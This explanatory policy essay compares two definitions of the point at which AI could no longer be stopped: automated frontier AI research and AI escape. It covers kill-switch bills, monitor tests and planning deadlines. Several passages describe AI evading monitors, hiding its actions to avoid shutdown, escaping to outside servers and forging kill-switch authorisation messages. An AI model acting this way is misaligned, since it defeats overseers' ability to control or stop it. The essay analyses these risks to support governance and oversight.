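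The limit on training runs would also weaken as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train, and inspectors can reliably find any group of more than 1,000, the training run has to shrink 100-fold to escape notice. If automated research doubled the pace of improvement, the time this takes would fall from about four years to two at the slow rate, and from just over a year to about seven months at the fast one.

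A halt becomes harder once a company has trained a model that can automate research, even if the company never uses the model. Training may require tens of thousands of chips, but a few can run the finished model. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. No country can yet prove to another that it has deleted every copy of a model. Barnett therefore rates developing such a model as "almost impossible" to reverse, and argues that governments should act before anyone trains one.

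This rating is a judgement based on the assumption that countries would demand high certainty about one another. They might accept less if they feared the alternative more. But the rating does show that the automation definition can place the point of no return too late for some purposes, since a model that could do the research would weaken an international halt even before anyone used it.

### A rule that takes 18 months

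Suppose a warning comes at month 6, and a national rule then takes 18 months to write, pass and put into force. AI starts doing most frontier AI research at month 12 and escapes at month 30.

The warning comes at month 6, and the rule takes effect at month 24. Under the escape definition, the government has 24 months after the warning, so the rule takes effect six months before the deadline. Under the automation definition, the government has only six months, so the rule is 12 months late. To meet the automation deadline, the government would have had to start at month −6, a year before the warning.

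To meet the escape deadline, a government could start drafting the rule as late as month 12, when automation arrives. A government that accepted the escape definition could therefore treat automation as its warning and still expect to finish in time. But it would have no margin for delay, and would be drafting the rule while the research changed faster than ever.

How useful the rule is when it takes effect at month 24 depends on the preceding year of automated research. If software doubled in efficiency every three months, it would be 16 times as efficient at month 24 as at month 12. A limit on computing power that seemed strict at month 12 would then allow a much more capable model. A requirement to maintain a working off switch would not weaken in the same way.

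The example also assumes that escape comes 18 months after automation. If the interval were about a year, which is the central guess from the forecasts, the AI would escape at month 24, just as the rule took effect. The rule would then fail under both definitions if it were even slightly late. But a government that had already drafted the rule and needed only six months to pass it could meet both deadlines.

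Eighteen months is a fairly normal pace for a legislature. On July 23, 2026, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require the developers of the most advanced AI to be able to throttle, suspend or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Four months later the bill had not passed. Its sponsor Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members arrived in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Otherwise the bill lapses and its supporters have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, companies will need time to comply.

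### Switching off an automated laboratory

The main objection to the automation definition is that people can switch off an automated laboratory. The developer still owns the building, the computers and the power supply, even when AI does the research. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes the RAND researcher Michael Vermeer as saying that a local off switch is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." OpenAI ended the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by stopping the test. If a technician can end the danger in an afternoon, automating AI research does not seem to be a point of no return.

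The objection is right about the equipment. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people also need to detect the dangerous activity, find its source, have the authority to stop it, and keep essential services running while they do. A developer has the authority and can usually find the source, but it may not detect the activity.

*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks designed to be hard to catch, running each attack ten times. The monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. They would presumably do better against clumsier misbehaviour, but a capable AI that wanted to avoid a shutdown would hide its actions carefully.

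People may also ignore the alarms they do get. Lermen describes a supervisor who has had five false alarms in a row and, when the sixth comes, just presses "OK". OpenAI's new procedure partly guards against this. When the monitor raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes. But if most alarms were false, staff might get into the habit of clearing them quickly.

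A lack of knowledge doesn't fully answer the objection, though. A company can switch off all its experiments without knowing which one is dangerous, and its managers have good enough reason to do so if they realise that nobody understands the research any more. Automation would close the window only if they didn't realise this or weren't willing to act on it.

### Soft and hard points of no return

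A distinction proposed in 2025 between a hard and a soft point of no return helps with the question of willingness. The hard point comes when AI systems are powerful enough to stop people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could still turn them off but will not, because AI has become too important to the economy, the armed forces or their private lives. The writer who proposed the distinction thought the soft point was likely to come first and would be about as difficult to reverse as the hard one.

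The escape definition is close to the hard point. Automation without escape could lead to the soft point, but not necessarily. A company might automate its laboratory while hardly anyone else depended on the results, and it could then stop with little harm to the public.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in 2025, then restored it for paying customers because so many users liked it. OpenAI could have refused, so this was a commercial decision rather than a loss of control. Shutting down a leading developer's research would harm the company far more than losing the goodwill of some users. Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch would be trivial to build, companies' incentives are "just not aligned" with using it, since they would lose business and help their competitors.

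The strongest objection to the idea of a soft point is that political will can recover. It can't recover if no institution remains independent enough to change course, so a soft point can still exist. But it would be very hard to recognise, because a government that has lost its independence looks much like one that hasn't yet decided to act.

In September 2026, willingness to slow down increased within days. An Anthropic researcher resigned over the risk of extinction. The company's chief executive then argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to slow down so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly backed the call.

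Much less happened in practice. Eleven weeks later, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days instead of 14.

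The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for self-improvement to reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, which would not cover even the 18 months in the example above. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months.

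The chance that political will recovers before the hard point depends on how long after the soft point it comes. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that a government becomes willing to order a shutdown. Over the 18 months between automation and escape in the example, the chance is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. Over three months it is about 14%. The 5% is invented, and a real government would be more likely to act just after an accident than at other times. But the calculation shows why people can accept that political will recovers and still worry about the soft point.

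The objection therefore refutes the claim that automation alone makes disaster unavoidable. It does not show that interventions that depend on reading the research would still work, or that people outside the company could intervene, since they may have no authority to switch anything off. Stopping one company would also leave its competitors running, and that company could start again with the same weights.

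### Interviews with 25 researchers

For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about automated research and where to draw limits. Nine were academics, seven worked at frontier developers, four had left such developers, and five came from other companies and nonprofits.

In 17 of the interviews, researchers raised the fear that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control it, which the study calls "adaptation lag". This is the main premise of the automation definition. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but in 16 interviews researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth, for instance because computing power would run short. Staff at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research,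 while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Later accounts give different figures for how many of the 25 were seriously worried. According to the study's abstract, 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and Lermen repeats that number. Bodkin and colleagues, using a chart in the same study, count 14 who rated it a serious or primary risk. The difference may come from how Field sorted the open-ended interview answers. Field developed the categories alone, used AI to help sort answers for the charts, and did not measure whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

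Both counts are majorities, but neither shows what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues did not choose interviewees at random and deliberately included some with contrarian views. The interviews also took place before most of the automation of 2026.

The researchers disagreed about "red lines", fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One who worked on forecasting said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk behind it. For example, the share of code that AI writes is easy to count, but AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and people there have not lost control. A red line at the moment when people can no longer oversee the research would be much closer to the danger, but nobody knows how to measure when that happens.

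The escape definition has the same problem, since a red line at copies on outside servers would miss a hidden deployment inside the company.

Another researcher said that red lines set too early could hold back useful work, while those set too late would be useless when needed. Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research, often without the interviewer suggesting it. A former employee of a frontier developer nevertheless saw an advantage in fixed limits, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Everyone can see what a simple rule requires, and a company can't get around it as easily as it could persuade a regulator to make an exception.

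### Observability, false alarms and lead time

Automation is easier to track from inside a company than from outside. Staff can see how much of the research is led by AI and how fast it is progressing, even if they disagree about which measure matters. Outsiders depend on what the company tells them, and 17 of the 25 researchers expected developers or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems for internal use. An escape may leave evidence on other people's computers, as the Hugging Face attack did, but a careful AI would try to leave none.

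The automation definition is more likely to cause false alarms. Its looser versions are already met, and a company could automate most of its research without losing control. Repeated claims that the point of no return had passed would make people less likely to believe the next one, or might convince them that nothing was left to do. The escape definition is more likely to give no warning when one is needed, because people can keep waiting while they lose their understanding of the research.

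These errors differ in how much harm they do. Let *p* be the chance that people will in practice be unable to prevent a disaster after automation, *c* the loss from preparing by the earlier deadline unnecessarily, and *L* the loss from preparing too late. Planning for the earlier deadline is worthwhile if *pL* is greater than *c*. If the loss from preparing too late would be 50 times the loss from preparing too early, *p* only has to exceed 2%.

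This argument could justify almost any early deadline, so it is important to keep *c* small. A long halt to AI research would make *c* large by delaying new medicines and other benefits. Barnett recommends preparations with a smaller *c*: tracking AI chips, developing ways to monitor how people use them, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and opening talks with China. These would make it easier to stop AI development later without stopping it now. They also resemble the transparency measures that several of the interviewed researchers preferred.

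The clearest advantage of the automation definition is lead time. In the example, it sets the deadline for preparations 18 months earlier. Barnett doubts that anyone could identify either deadline in advance, because nobody knows what abilities a model will have until it is trained. Planning for the earlier event leaves some room for this uncertainty.

### Automation as the planning deadline, escape as the final limit

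People could use both dates. They would aim to finish their preparations before AI does most frontier AI research, and treat escape as the time after which they could no longer remove the system. In the example, the planning deadline would be month 12 and the final limit would be month 30.

Using both definitions avoids the worst mistake each one encourages. People who accepted only the escape definition might spend months 6 to 12 waiting for a clearer warning, while those who accepted only the automation definition might give up at month 12, with 18 months still left to retrain models, order a pause or shut down a laboratory. A rule introduced at month 24 would be late but still worth having if it required a working off switch.

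Before the planning deadline, governments and companies should decide who may order a shutdown. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that proposals for kill switches leave unclear who would use them, what they would turn off, and what would justify using them. Settling these questions before automation would spare officials from debating them during an emergency, when they might understand very little of what the AI was doing.

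Some technical measures also need an early start. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests building chips that stop working unless they receive an authorised message every minute. Officials could shut the chips down by not sending the message, and a company could not simply ignore an order. But chips already in data centres would not have this feature, and manufacturers would need time to design and install replacements. The system would also fail if officials sent the messages automatically, or if an AI learned to forge them.

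Using two dates requires an exception for cases where an AI escapes before AI research is automated. If a dangerous AI is likely to escape at month 9 and automation will not arrive until month 12, the planning deadline has to be month 9. An international halt may need a still earlier date, before anyone trains a model that can automate research. A later final limit also gives anyone who dislikes the planning deadline an excuse to miss it. A government could reduce that temptation by attaching to the earlier date a specific duty that takes effect without another vote, such as a legal waiting period before a company uses a new model for AI research.
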